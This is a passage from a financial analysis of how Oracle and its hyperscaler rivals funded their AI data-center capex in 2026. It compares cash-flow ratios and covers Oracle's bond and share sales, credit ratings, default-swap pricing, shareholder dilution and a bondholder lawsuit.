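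A healthy sector wouldn't necessarily protect Oracle either. JPMorgan calculated in October that the world's listed technology companies would still have a surplus of about $400 billion this year, according to 许, in *摩根大通：新云厂商融资承压难撼AI基建周期，科技板块今年仍有4000亿美元盈余*. Responding to worries about small companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, the bank argued that the hyperscalers could take over their share of construction if they ran out of money. That is less reassuring for the owners of a company that might be replaced than for people who just want the data centers built.

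To refute Hoffman's argument, Oracle's defenders would have to show that its contracts will bring in enough cash, early enough, to cover rent, interest and repayments, and that Oracle can raise the rest of the money it needs at a cost that leaves a profit. Signed contracts alone don't show this. Those who say Oracle and its rivals differed only in timing would have to show that the rivals now depend on outside money as heavily as Oracle does and get it on similar terms. A few quarters of negative free cash flow at the rivals are far from enough to show that.

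Even if both replies are right, the race might be too expensive for everyone. Hoffman moved toward that view in an October column, *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them* (2026), which described the hyperscalers as "spending themselves into oblivion."

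## How much of its building each company pays for itself

Hoffman's argument depends on a wide gap between Oracle and its four rivals, which existed in February 2026. In the latest twelve months reported by then, Oracle spent $1.59 on buildings and equipment for every dollar of cash its business brought in, while the four rivals together spent 65 cents. By the autumn, Amazon had spent more than it brought in over a full year, and Alphabet and Meta had done so for at least one quarter. The gap has narrowed, mostly because the rivals' spending rose relative to the cash they brought in. Its remaining size depends partly on how you count the money that Oracle's customers pay in advance.

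### Five companies at two dates

The first row for each company covers the latest twelve months for which results were known in February 2026, and the other rows show the latest results. Alphabet and Amazon published their 2025 figures a day or two after Hoffman's column. Most of the numbers are the companies' own figures or simple sums of them. Alphabet's latest twelve-month totals come from opencapital.sh, which collects regulatory filings. Meta's latest quarterly figures combine capex from EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) with free cash flow from EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

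| $ billion | Period | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Year to November 2025 | 22.3 | 35.5 | −13.2 | 159% |
| | Year to August 2026 | 47.0 | 75.7 | −28.7 | 161% |
| | June–August 2026 | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |
| Amazon | Year to December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 | 92% |
| | Year to September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 | 125% |
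| Alphabet | Year to December 2025 | 164.7 | 91.4 | 73.3 | 56% |
| | Year to September 2026 | 179.6 | 159.8 | 19.7 | 89% |
| | July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 | 121% |
| Meta | Year to December 2025 | 115.8 | 72.2 | 43.6 | 62% |
| | July–September 2026 | 32.8 | 34.9 | −2.1 | 106% |
| Microsoft | Year to December 2025 | 160.5 | 83.1 | 77.4 | 52% |
| | July–September 2026 | – | – | 18.6 | under 100% |

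The companies calculate capex differently. Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds from equipment sales, which slightly lowers its ratio, while Meta adds principal payments on finance leases, which slightly raises its ratio. Oracle had not yet reported results for September to November as of early December 2026.

The February rows support Hoffman on Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft's operations brought in almost twice what it spent on building in 2025. Amazon fits less well, because it had only 8 cents of each dollar of operating cash flow left after capex. In the same week as the column, Amazon said it expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026, 43% more than its operations had brought in the year before. Those two numbers, both in Amazon's own press release, were enough to work out that it would need savings or outside money within months unless its cash flow grew at an extraordinary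 rate.

Amazon now has a bigger shortfall than Oracle in dollars, but its business still paid for 80% of its capex over the latest twelve months, compared with 62% for Oracle. Oracle's percentage also includes a lot of money from customers for computing that Oracle hasn't delivered yet.

### Oracle

Oracle's capex was 47% of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2022, 51% in fiscal 2023 and 37% in fiscal 2024. The ratio jumped to 102% in fiscal 2025 and 174% in fiscal 2026, when Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capex and generated $32.0 billion of operating cash flow. From fiscal 2022 to fiscal 2026, operating cash flow more than tripled, while capex grew about twelvefold.

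Oracle's position appeared to improve in the latest quarter. It reported operating cash flow of $23 billion for June to August 2026, up 184% from a year earlier, and the ratio fell to 123%. Alphabet's ratio for July to September was almost the same, at 121%, but these two numbers alone are not enough to conclude that the companies were in the same position.

However, $23 billion is more than Oracle's operations brought in during all of fiscal 2025, and more than its revenue for the quarter, which was $19.3 billion. The cash a business has left after paying its operating costs is normally less than its revenue. Oracle's was higher because $11.4 billion of the inflow was customer prepayments.

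The time of year also contributed to the jump in Oracle's ratio of capex to operating cash flow. Many of its customers pay for a year of software support around the start of its fiscal year, so cash flow tends to be strong from June to August and weak in the autumn. In 2025 Oracle's operations brought in $8.1 billion from June to August and only $2.1 billion from September to November. Capex in that autumn quarter was $12.0 billion, nearly six times the operating cash flow. Another jump in the ratio in Oracle's next quarterly report wouldn't by itself mean that anything had gone wrong.

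### Taking the prepayments out

There are two reasonable ways to adjust for the $11.4 billion, and they give very different answers.

| June–August 2026, $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Free cash flow | Capex ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 23.1 | 28.5 | −5.4 | 123% |
| Prepayments removed from inflow only | 11.7 | 28.5 | −16.8 | 244% |
| Prepayments removed from inflow and capex | 11.7 | 17.1 | −5.4 | 146% |

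Subtracting the prepayments only from inflow treats them as outside financing, much like a loan that Oracle repays in computing instead of cash. By this measure, Oracle's ordinary business paid for 41% of the equipment and buildings it bought, and investors and prepaying customers paid for the rest. This is the right figure for judging how much building Oracle's own business could support.

This measure overstates how much money Oracle needs to raise, though, because Oracle wouldn't have bought those chips without the prepayments. Removing the $11.4 billion from capex as well treats the chips as the customer's purchase, with Oracle passing the money on to the supplier. Oracle's ordinary business covered 68% of the remaining capex, which Oracle has to fund itself.

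Free cash flow is the same in the first and third rows because subtracting equal amounts from inflow and capex leaves the difference unchanged. The ratio of capex to inflow does change, which makes the reported figure misleading. Suppose a company brings in $10 million and spends $20 million on its own servers, a ratio of 200%. If a customer then gives it $80 million to buy chips, and it buys them, it has brought in $90 million and spent $100 million, a ratio of 111%. It still has to find another $10 million. Adding the same amount to both sides of a ratio pulls it toward 100%, so the larger the prepayments, the healthier a company with a shortfall will look.

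When customers supply the chips themselves, neither Oracle's cash inflow nor its capex rises. The $75 billion hardware total Oracle gave in June combines the two arrangements. If the customers who prepaid this summer had supplied the chips instead, Oracle would have reported a ratio of 146% while building the same data centers for the same customers. This seems like a good reason to prefer the third row when comparing Oracle with its rivals.

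The third row assumes that Oracle spent all of the $11.4 billion in the quarter it arrived. If Oracle had spent only half by the end of August, the adjusted capex would be $22.8 billion and the ratio 195%. If it had spent none, the ratio would be 244%, and Oracle would have started September holding billions of dollars that it owed to chip suppliers. The true ratio is therefore between 146% and 244%, well above Alphabet's 121%.

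This report adjusts Oracle's figures for customer prepayments but not Alphabet's. Prepayments were about half of Oracle's inflow and 6% of Alphabet's. They added $2.6 billion to Alphabet's cash in the latest quarter, and removing all of it from inflow would raise the company's ratio from 121% to 129%.

A cruder measure compares capex with revenue. Oracle's capex in the quarter was 148% of its revenue, or 89% without the prepaid chips. Meta's was 54% and Alphabet's 40%. For fiscal 2027, Oracle now expects revenue of at least $90 billion, and its June forecast implied reported capex of $90 billion to $95 billion, so it would spend about as much on construction and equipment as it makes in sales.

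Some of Oracle's improvement remains after the adjustment. Removing fiscal 2026's much smaller prepayments from both inflow and capex puts capex at 186% of inflow for that year, compared with 146% for the latest quarter. This slightly overstates the improvement because it compares a seasonally strong quarter with a full year. But the $11.7 billion that Oracle's business brought in without prepayments was about 44% more than its entire inflow in the same months of 2025, which is a lot of growth for a company whose older software business is shrinking.

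### Amazon

Amazon was the first of the four companies to have a full year of negative free cash flow. Its ratio was 67% in 2024, 92% in 2025 and 125% in the year to September 2026. According to Amazon (2026), its free cash flow went from an inflow of $14.8 billion to an outflow of $42.4 billion in a year.

Operating cash flow rose by $37.6 billion, or 29%, over the same period. Capex rose by $94.8 billion, or about $2.50 for each extra dollar of operating cash flow.

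Amazon's quarterly figures are harder to interpret than its annual ones. Shoppers pay at once and Amazon pays its suppliers weeks later, so its cash rises during the holidays and falls early in the new year. Nearly 40% of its operating cash flow for 2025 came in the last three months. Amazon also moved Prime Day, its big summer sale, from July to June in most large countries. Sales growth for July to September would have been about 4 percentage points higher without the change.

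The twelve-month figure avoids nearly all of this, because the year to September 2026 contains one holiday season and, in most places, one Prime Day. (The year to June 2026 contained two Prime Days, one in July 2025 and one in June 2026.) It's therefore hard to attribute Amazon's shortfall to the calendar.

In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capex plan from $200 billion to $220 billion. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that chief executive Andy Jassy stood by the higher figure in October, compared with $128 billion in 2025. The total includes robots and satellites as well as data centers.

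Jassy argues that the cloud business will grow enough to cover the spending. AWS revenue rose 39% in the latest quarter, to an annual rate of $184 billion, and he expects growth of more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Two years at 40% would take that rate to about $360 billion. If AWS still earned 39 cents of operating income per dollar of sales, its annual operating income would rise by nearly $70 billion, more than the current shortfall. But this would eliminate the shortfall only if capex stopped rising in the meantime, and a cloud business can't double its sales without building much more.

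Even so, the part of Amazon that does the spending already made $17.8 billion of operating income in three months, compared with $6.7 billion for all of Oracle.

### Alphabet

Alphabet moved the furthest in the shortest time. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, sets out the accounts in detail, and together with the filings they give this sequence:

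| $ billion | Operating cash flow | Capex | Capex ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 49% |
| October–December 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 53% |
| January–March 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 78% |
| April–June 2026 | 39.1 | 44.9 | 115% |
| July–September 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | 121% |

Most of the change came from capex, which more than doubled. If operating cash flow had stayed at its level of a year earlier, the latest ratio would still have been 106%. The other 15 points came from operating cash flow, which fell 13% even though operating income rose 30%.

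The explanation is working capital, the money tied up in day-to-day business. A company can record a profit on a sale before the customer pays, and it spends cash on inventory before recording the expense. Items like these reduced Alphabet's operating cash flow by $17.4 billion in the latest quarter, after adding $3.8 billion a year earlier.

Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion at the end of September 2026. Alphabet didn't explain the increase, but it has begun selling complete systems built around its own AI chips, called TPUs, and it would need to hold stock to sell them. If that is the reason, the money should come back as customers take delivery. Until then, the spending makes Alphabet's operating cash flow look worse than the underlying business. Oracle's situation is roughly the reverse, because it has been paid before delivering, which makes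 its operating cash flow look better.

Alphabet recorded a $3.5 billion charge for a European fine in the summer of 2025, before paying it (Alphabet, 2025). The charge reduced profit in that quarter, but a fine reduces operating cash flow only when the company pays it. Even if Alphabet had paid all of it in July to September 2026, adding it back would lower the ratio only to 112%. Adding back the quarter's $3.2 billion of inventory as well would lower it to 105%.

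Alphabet's ratio for the quarter falls below 100% only after adding back most of the working capital drain. Adding back all of it gives 86%, which is too generous, because a cloud business that keeps doubling its sales will keep having more unpaid invoices, and Alphabet will still have taxes to pay. Over the first nine months of 2026, which evens out some of the quarterly swings, the ratio was 104%, or about 96% without the inventory. It has been close to 100% this year and is now rising above it.

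Alphabet's own business paid for 82% of its capex in the quarter, and the rest came from outside. Luke Lango, an independent technology analyst quoted in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026), therefore overstated the change when he wrote that Alphabet was now building "with shareholders' money instead of its own cash." But Google Services, the segment that includes search and YouTube and is the cash cow in Hoffman's argument, no longer covers capex by itself. Its operating income was $12.2 billion less than Alphabet's capex.

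Operating cash flow doesn't deduct wages paid in shares, which makes Alphabet's ratio, and to some extent the others', look better. Alphabet paid its staff $8.6 billion in shares in the quarter. If it had paid them in cash instead, its ratio would have been 153%.

S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Alphabet had raised its 2026 capex forecast from between $180 billion and $190 billion to between $195 billion and $205 billion, with about 60% going on servers. That leaves $63 billion to $73 billion for the last three months of the year. If operating cash flow in those months grows at the 13% rate of the first nine, it will be about $59 billion, and capex will be between 106% and 123% of it. Gerut puts Alphabet's 2027 capex at $300 billion. Operating cash flow would have to grow by two-thirds from its current twelve-month level to cover that.

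### Meta and Microsoft

Meta's July to September shortfall was only $2.1 billion, and it is the least convincing negative number in the table because Meta, unlike the other companies, deducts principal payments on finance leases from free cash flow. Those payments came to about $2.5 billion in 2025. If they were close to that in the latest quarter alone, Meta's free cash flow would have been slightly positive under the other companies' definition.

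Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes the pressure on Meta's profit and free cash flow to billions of dollars of legal settlements as well as to AI spending. According to Meta (2026), costs rose 68% and operating income fell 37%, to $13.0 billion, even though revenue grew 26%. Settlement payments of a little over $2 billion would account for the whole cash shortfall. But companies often record a settlement before they pay it, so Meta may still have to pay some of the money.

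Meta expects capital spending of $135 billion to $145 billion for 2026, having raised the bottom of the range in October. Its operations brought in $115.8 billion in 2025, so they would have to bring in 17% to 25% more this year to cover that spending. Its advertising business is growing about that fast, which is why its free cash flow is staying near zero instead of falling as Amazon's has.

Microsoft is the only one of the five that still clearly covers its building costs with its own cash. It had $18.6 billion left after capital spending in July to September 2026, down from $25.7 billion in the same months of 2025. The amount varies widely from quarter to quarter and was only $5.9 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so one good quarter is weak evidence of what will follow. Microsoft also gets some of its data centers through finance leases, which its cash capital spending doesn't include.

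### Could they slow down?

A ratio above 100% may mean that a company can't cover its needs, or only that it has chosen to build very fast. One way to tell is to compare each company's latest operating cash flow with its capex from the year before. Amazon's cash flow would have covered that capex with about $52 billion to spare, and Alphabet's with about $102 billion. Both shortfalls are less than a year old and come entirely from the latest increase in spending.

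At half or a third of its actual pace, Oracle too would have covered its building costs with cash from its operations, but only barely, and before paying its dividend of nearly $6 billion a year. It spent $27.4 billion in the year to August 2025, and its operations brought in $47.0 billion over the following year. But as much as $16 billion of the $47.0 billion was prepayments for chips that Oracle would not have bought at the slower pace, which leaves a surplus of perhaps $4 billion.

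Oracle also has less choice about how fast it builds, because stopping would break its contracts with customers. Amazon and Alphabet have cloud contracts too, and S&P Global reports that Alphabet has been so short of capacity that it is renting some from other providers at higher cost. Slowing down would hurt both companies, but their businesses already make plenty of money.

### Epoch AI's projection

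Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, tried to work out when the five companies' capex would overtake their operating cash flow. It took both figures from the companies' regulatory filings and matched each of Oracle's fiscal quarters with the calendar quarter it overlaps most. It counted only cash paid for property and equipment, leaving out new finance leases because companies pay little cash when they sign them.

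It then fitted a trend of constant percentage growth to the twelve quarters from April 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to March 2026. Combined operating cash flow was growing by about 23% a year and capex by about 70%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

You can check this roughly with the 2025 figures in the table above. The five companies' capex was 68% of their operating cash flow. If capex grows by 70% a year and operating cash flow by 23%, the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.70 ÷ 1.23, or about 1.38 a year. So the time it takes to reach 100% is:

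ln(1 ÷ 0.68) ÷ ln(1.38) ≈ 1.2 years

The middle of 2025 plus 1.2 years is September 2026. The crossing happened at about that time, since the combined shortfall Ehsan reported in late October was the first on record.

Epoch AI did less well on the individual companies.

| | Projected crossing | What had happened by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | Over 100% since fiscal 2025 |
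| Amazon | About the time of the analysis | Over 100% for the latest twelve months |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | Negative in the second and third quarters of 2026 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | Slightly negative in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | Still positive |

Alphabet's first negative quarter came three quarters earlier than projected, and Meta's came a year earlier. Judging the projection by single quarters is slightly unfair, because a company can have a bad quarter well before its trend turns negative. Alphabet's free cash flow for the latest twelve months was still positive. If its spending for the rest of 2026 goes to plan and its operating cash flow grows at the rate assumed earlier, the twelve-month figure will turn negative in December, only one quarter ahead of the projection. Meta's negative quarter might also not be negative under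 Epoch AI's definition, which leaves out lease payments.

Still, both misses are in the same direction because the five companies' capex doubled in the first nine months of 2026, outpacing its 70% trend. Their operating cash flow rose 29%, which beat its 23% trend by too little to offset the extra capex.

Epoch AI found that the combined crossing falls anywhere between the second and fourth quarters of 2026, depending on when in 2022 or 2023 the operating cash flow trend starts. Adjusting for seasonal variation delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI described the lines as simple extrapolations, not comprehensive forecasts, and didn't try to model whether AI spending would make operating cash flow grow faster.

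That last omission matters most beyond this year. If the same trends continue to the end of 2028, the five companies will be spending about twice what their operations bring in, and it's doubtful that lenders and shareholders would fund the other half. Either the new data centers must bring in a lot more cash, or capex has to slow down. AWS's accelerating growth is some evidence for the first possibility, though Amazon's free cash flow has kept falling.

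## Where the outside money comes from and what it costs

Investors have given Oracle all the money it asked for in 2026, but they now charge much more for it. In February its new 10-year bonds paid 1.45 percentage points more than US government bonds. In November its banks began marketing a 20-year bond at about 3.6 points more than government bonds. Oracle also sold shares that month at $116, compared with a market price of $160 the day after it announced the February plan. Its rivals also sought money from investors in 2026, and Alphabet sold more than twice as much stock as Oracle.

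### From $50 billion to $70 billion

| Date | What Oracle sold | $ billion | Oracle's fiscal year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Bonds | 18 | 2026 |
| 2 February 2026 | Bonds | 25 | 2026 |
| 2 February 2026 | Mandatory convertible preferred stock | 5 | 2026 |
| June–August 2026 | Shares, at the market price | 20 | 2027 |
| 2 November 2026 | Bonds | 10 | 2027 |
| 2 November 2026 | Shares, at a fixed price | 10 | 2027 |

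By the end of August, Oracle had carried out its February plan exactly. It raised $50 billion, half as debt through the February bonds and half as equity through preferred stock and an at-the-market sale completed over the summer. The fiscal 2026 totals Oracle gave in June, $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity, differ only because they cover different months.

BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle plans to raise US$20B through bonds and stock sales* (2026) reported the further sales on 2 November, five days after Oracle had pledged to raise no more than $20 billion of additional financing through fiscal 2030. The sales used that entire allowance and brought Oracle's fundraising total for calendar 2026 to $70 billion, 40% more than the top of the February range.

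In June Oracle had forecast about $40 billion of fundraising for fiscal 2027, and the summer and November sales total exactly that, so the amount was predictable. The timing was surprising because Oracle had told investors in February, March and June that it didn't expect to issue more bonds in 2026.

Two months is a small difference, but investors had valued the February plan largely for its certainty, which didn't quite last through 2026. In IFR's *US$50bn funding blitz shows Oracle’s market access* (2026), Tom Murphy, who runs investment-grade credit at Columbia Threadneedle, said the plan had removed a threat hanging over Oracle, "at least for 2026."

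Oracle's plans had also exceeded analysts' forecasts. In February analysts expected its free cash flow to total about minus $63 billion over the three fiscal years to May 2028, according to LSEG data in IFR, but Oracle raised more than $63 billion in ten months.

### What lenders charge

Bond investors usually quote a company's borrowing cost as a spread, the extra yield over a US Treasury bond of the same maturity. The spread separates the risk of lending to that company from the general level of interest rates.

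In September 2025 Oracle sold a 40-year bond at a spread of 1.37 percentage points over Treasuries, according to Treasury & Risk's *Oracle raises 18 billion in second biggest bond sale this year* (2025). By February, spreads on the September bonds had widened by 0.6 to 0.8 points. TwentyFour Asset Management's *Oracle clears the supply cloud with record demand* (2026) put the spread on Oracle's existing 10-year bonds at about 1.75 points before the fundraising plan came out, and on the new 10-year bonds at 1.45 points.

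The average US company in Oracle's rating band, BBB, was then paying about 0.95 points, so Oracle paid roughly half a point more than is typical for its rating. On $25 billion, that adds $125 million a year, less than 1% of Oracle's operating income. The premium over its rivals was probably larger, because they have better ratings and better-rated companies normally pay less, but it still would not be ruinous.

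November was much more expensive. EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026) gives the final rates:

| Due | $ billion | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 2.00 | 7.000% |
| 2031 | 1.75 | 7.450% |
| 2033 | 2.25 | 7.850% |
| 2037 | 2.50 | 8.000% |
| 2046 | 1.50 | 8.650% |

Together these notes cost Oracle about $777 million a year in interest, an average rate of 7.8%. The 3.6-point spread on the 20-year notes was the banks' opening price, as reported in the Chinese financial press (金融界, *甲骨文(ORCL.US)重返债市！拟发100亿美元债券，为AI基建“补血*, 2026). Banks tend to start high and lower the rate as orders come in, so the final spread may have been a little smaller. Even so, Oracle was paying more than twice the spread it had paid in September 2025 for a loan half as long, although shorter bonds usually carry narrower spreads.

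For the $6 million rack of servers in the earlier example, paying 7.8% instead of 6% cuts the gain from about $1.4 million to about $1 million, and at the lower rent of $1.3 million a year the company roughly breaks even. Oracle should judge new projects by the 7.8% rate because that is what its newest money cost. Its average cost of money is different, since much of its older debt is cheaper and its shareholders expect a higher return than its lenders.

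TwentyFour and Bank of America's analysts both blamed last winter's weakness in bonds mainly on uncertainty about the supply of new bonds. The market's first reaction to the February announcement supported this, because spreads on Oracle's existing bonds fell by about 0.3 percentage points even though the company was about to sell $25 billion of new ones.

Oracle paid far more than in February, although the October limit should have helped in the same way if supply were still the main problem. Investors may have doubted the limit because Oracle had just dropped its expectation that it would issue no more bonds. Meta and Microsoft also crowded the market by raising tens of billions of dollars within the same few weeks. But such a large change is hard to explain unless lenders had become more worried about being repaid.

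### Ratings and the price of insurance

| | February 2026 | November 2026 | Steps above junk in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | Baa2, negative outlook | Baa2, negative outlook | 2 |
| S&P | BBB, negative outlook | BBB- | 1 |
| Fitch | BBB, stable outlook | BBB | 2 |

A negative outlook means that the agency may lower the rating over the next year or two. S&P lowered Oracle's rating on 9 July. Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reported that S&P then gave Oracle a stable outlook, which means it wasn't signaling another cut. Oracle's shares rose 2.7% that day, which suggests that shareholders had expected the downgrade or didn't much care. 东方财富网's *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reported that Moody's kept both its rating and its negative outlook when Oracle sold the November notes.

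The four rivals' ratings are all at least three steps above S&P's rating of Oracle. Another cut by S&P wouldn't force every bond fund to sell Oracle's debt, because Bloomberg's widely used bond indexes use the middle of the three agencies' ratings. Those indexes would treat the debt as junk only if a second agency also downgraded Oracle to junk.

Oracle's bond prices have implied a lower credit rating than its actual one all year. The Star's *Oracle US$25bil bond frenzy helps ease fears* (2026) reported that Oracle's debt had traded like junk for weeks before the February sale, and Stanciuc's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* (2026) described the same thing in July.

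Some critics think the rating agencies are wrong. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, argued that S&P was giving Oracle more time than S&P's own figures justified. Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, went further and called the ratings six steps too high. He put Oracle's debt at 9.3 times a year's earnings, when an investment-grade company should have about 3. That ratio depends heavily on whether promised rent counts as debt. Dubitsky has been predicting since December 2025 that Oracle will fall to junk, so the S&P downgrade counts in his favor, but he is also not a neutral source.

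According to Dubitsky, credit default swaps on Oracle's debt cost around 3% a year (300 basis points) on 12 November, up from under 0.6% a year before. At that rate, a lender would pay about $300,000 a year to insure $10 million of the debt.

You can turn that price into a rough probability of default. If lenders expect to recover 40% of their money after a default (a common assumption), then:

Yearly default probability ≈ swap price ÷ (1 − recovery rate) = 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5%

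A 5% chance of default each year comes to 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, over five years. The same calculation gives about 5% at the earlier price. Both numbers are too high as forecasts, because sellers of the insurance charge for bearing the risk as well as for the expected loss. TwentyFour also pointed out that people use Oracle's swaps to bet on OpenAI's fate, so part of the price may come from traders who own no Oracle bonds. The fivefold increase is still hard to dismiss, though I wouldn't conclude from it that Oracle has a one-in-four chance of default.

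### What a falling share price does to the owners

A company that wants to raise a fixed sum has to sell more shares when the price is lower. Oracle had 2.88 billion shares in June 2026, before most or all of the at-the-market sale. This is what $20 billion would have taken at four different prices:

| Share price | Date of that price | New shares | Increase in share count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About $340 | Peak, September 2025 | 59 million | 2.0% |
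| $160.06 | 2 February 2026 | 125 million | 4.3% |
| $136.48 | End of that week | 147 million | 5.1% |
| $116.00 | November 2026 sale | 172 million | 6.0% |

Oracle needed to sell almost three times as many new shares at $116 as at the peak price to buy the same number of chips. Someone who owned 1% of the company would have been left with 0.94% after a sale at $116, compared with 0.98% after one at the peak.

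Selling shares at $116 makes the existing owners poorer only if the shares are worth more than that. If $116 is the right price, the owners give up a larger part of a less valuable company, but they get full value for it in cash. In that case, their loss came from the earlier fall in the share price, not from the sale. Oracle's managers presumably believe the shares are worth more than $116, since they keep telling investors how profitable the contracts will be.

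The November sale had a more direct cost. Oracle sold 86.2 million shares at 11.2% below the previous closing price of $130.67. If that closing price was fair, the discount transferred about $1.2 billion from existing owners to the buyers. Some discount is normal when a company sells so many shares at once, and the at-the-market program avoided it by selling slowly over a summer. But 11% looks like the markdown that Myers and Majluf predicted, and it's much clearer than any move in the stock on the first morning in February.

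Oracle pays $325 million a year in dividends on the preferred stock, which has done badly for its buyers so far. They paid $5 billion, and on the usual terms for this kind of security they would receive common shares worth about $3.6 billion if it converted with the common stock at $116. The share price could still recover before the conversion date.

Altogether, Oracle has sold $35 billion of equity in 2026. That is 7.6% of what the whole company was worth on 2 February.

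### What the rivals raised

IFR called Oracle the first hyperscaler "to blink on the public equity side." Alphabet followed in June, selling $84.75 billion of stock shortly before it reported negative quarterly free cash flow for the first time. Alphabet's market value had first passed $4 trillion in January, so the sale was worth only about 2% of the company.

Meta followed in October, issuing new stock for the first time since 2013, as Hoffman (2026) reported in *Meta announces $95B offering to fund AI*. Only $35 billion of the $95 billion was on sale, split into $22.5 billion of common stock and $12.5 billion of mandatory convertible preferred stock, according to TechSpot's *Meta plans $95 billion stock offering to fuel AI spending* (2026). Meta hadn't agreed terms for the other $60 billion and didn't expect to start selling it before 2027, EconoTimes reported in *Meta Launches $35 Billion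 Stock Offerings, Outlines Up to $60 Billion More* (2026).

That later money would come from a new class of nonvoting shares, whose announcement Riley (2026) covered in *Meta beats on revenue and splits its stock with nonvoting shares*. The shares let Meta sell a large part of the company without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control. They could also help Zuckerberg pay a possible wealth tax in California, according to Almazora (2026) in *Meta plots $95B stock offering as AI spending drains cash flow*, so Meta may not have created them only to pay for chips.

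Meta is also selling the common stock through forward agreements. In these deals, banks usually borrow existing shares and sell them to investors immediately. The company delivers new shares to the banks later and is paid then. Meta can therefore fix a price close to today's before it needs the cash. Oracle, by contrast, was due the money from its November sale two days after pricing.

Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds in October, its first in dollars since 2017. EconoTimes' *Oracle's $10B Stock, $10B Notes and Microsoft's $25B Notes Total $45B* (2026) counted them with Oracle's sales as part of the same rush to raise money for AI. Microsoft still covers its capex from its own cash, so it borrowed by choice. Three months of free cash flow at the latest rate would repay about 75% of the bonds. Amazon has less choice because its spending now exceeds its operating cash flow, and it has had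 to use savings and take on more debt.

Oracle's fundraising no longer stands out in dollars, but it still does relative to operating cash flow. Alphabet's stock sale was worth about 47% of its latest annual operating cash flow, and the $35 billion that Meta launched was worth 30% of its operating cash flow for 2025. Oracle's $35 billion was worth 74%, or more than 110% if you leave out customers' prepayments.

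### Savings, debts and payments that could stop

The February bonds took Oracle's debt to almost $133 billion, by IFR's count. That was about six and a half times its operating income for fiscal 2026, while Meta and Amazon each owed less than one year's operating income.

Much of Oracle's debt is unrelated to AI. According to IFR, Oracle borrowed heavily in the 2010s to buy other companies and its own shares, and the buybacks doubled Larry Ellison's percentage stake. So Oracle had already used a good deal of its borrowing capacity before the most expensive construction boom in its history began. Some of that borrowing went to buying back the kind of shares it's now selling.

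IFR reported in February that analysts expected Oracle's debt to reach nearly $300 billion by the end of the decade. Oracle can't come close to that by selling bonds if it keeps to its October limit, which exempts only refinancing. It also plans to use vendor financing, so it may owe suppliers more, but either the analysts or Oracle will still be badly wrong about how much it needs to borrow.

Oracle raised $68 billion between September 2025 and August 2026. Over the same twelve months, its free cash flow was minus $28.7 billion and it paid nearly $6 billion in dividends, which left around $33 billion to repay old debt or keep as cash. This makes the November sale look better, because Oracle seems to have raised the money well before it was running out. But Oracle also forecast at least $60 billion of capex by May 2027, so the $33 billion wouldn't have lasted long without more cash from customers.

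Cutting payments to shareholders is the easiest way to save cash without slowing construction, and the rivals had large payments to cut. The five companies' buybacks fell 83% in the first nine months of 2026, according to 李. Alphabet and Meta saved $66.5 billion by stopping theirs. That is about as much as Oracle's revenue for fiscal 2026, and several times the $11.2 billion by which Alphabet and Meta's combined capex exceeded their operating cash flow in the latest quarter.

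The dividend is the only large payment of this sort Oracle has left. Suspending it would close about a fifth of the latest annual shortfall. In about 20 months it would save $10 billion, as much as the November share sale raised, without giving new buyers a discount. Companies dislike cutting dividends because shareholders tend to treat a cut as a sign of distress, and Oracle's shareholders are already nervous. Still, it's a little odd to sell new shares at 11% below the market price while paying dividends on existing ones.

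A rival can free up cash for capex by cutting buybacks, but only until they reach zero. Alphabet and Meta have reached that point, so they will have to cover future increases in capex some other way, and both have already started selling stock.

### The bondholders who sued

On 14 January 2026 the Ohio Carpenters' Pension Plan sued on behalf of investors who bought the $18 billion of bonds Oracle sold in September 2025. Its central claim is that Oracle hadn't told investors it needed to raise a "significant amount of additional debt" for its AI construction (Treasury & Risk, 2026). The pension plan also accuses the banks that sold the bonds of making misleading statements (9fin, 2026).

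According to Insurance Journal (2026), Oracle returned to the market seven weeks after the bond sale for $38 billion of loans for two data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that would serve OpenAI. The bonds dropped and began trading like the debt of companies with lower ratings. The bondholders base their case on these events.

Oracle hadn't missed a payment, but bondholders can lose money without a default. When investors demand a higher yield from a company, its existing bonds fall in price because they still pay the old rate. A mix of long and short bonds might lose about 8% of its value for each percentage point that yields rise. The spreads on the September bonds widened by roughly 0.7 points, which would mean a loss of about 5.6%, or $1 billion on $18 billion. IFR put the paper losses at a little over $1 billion in February, even after a rally.

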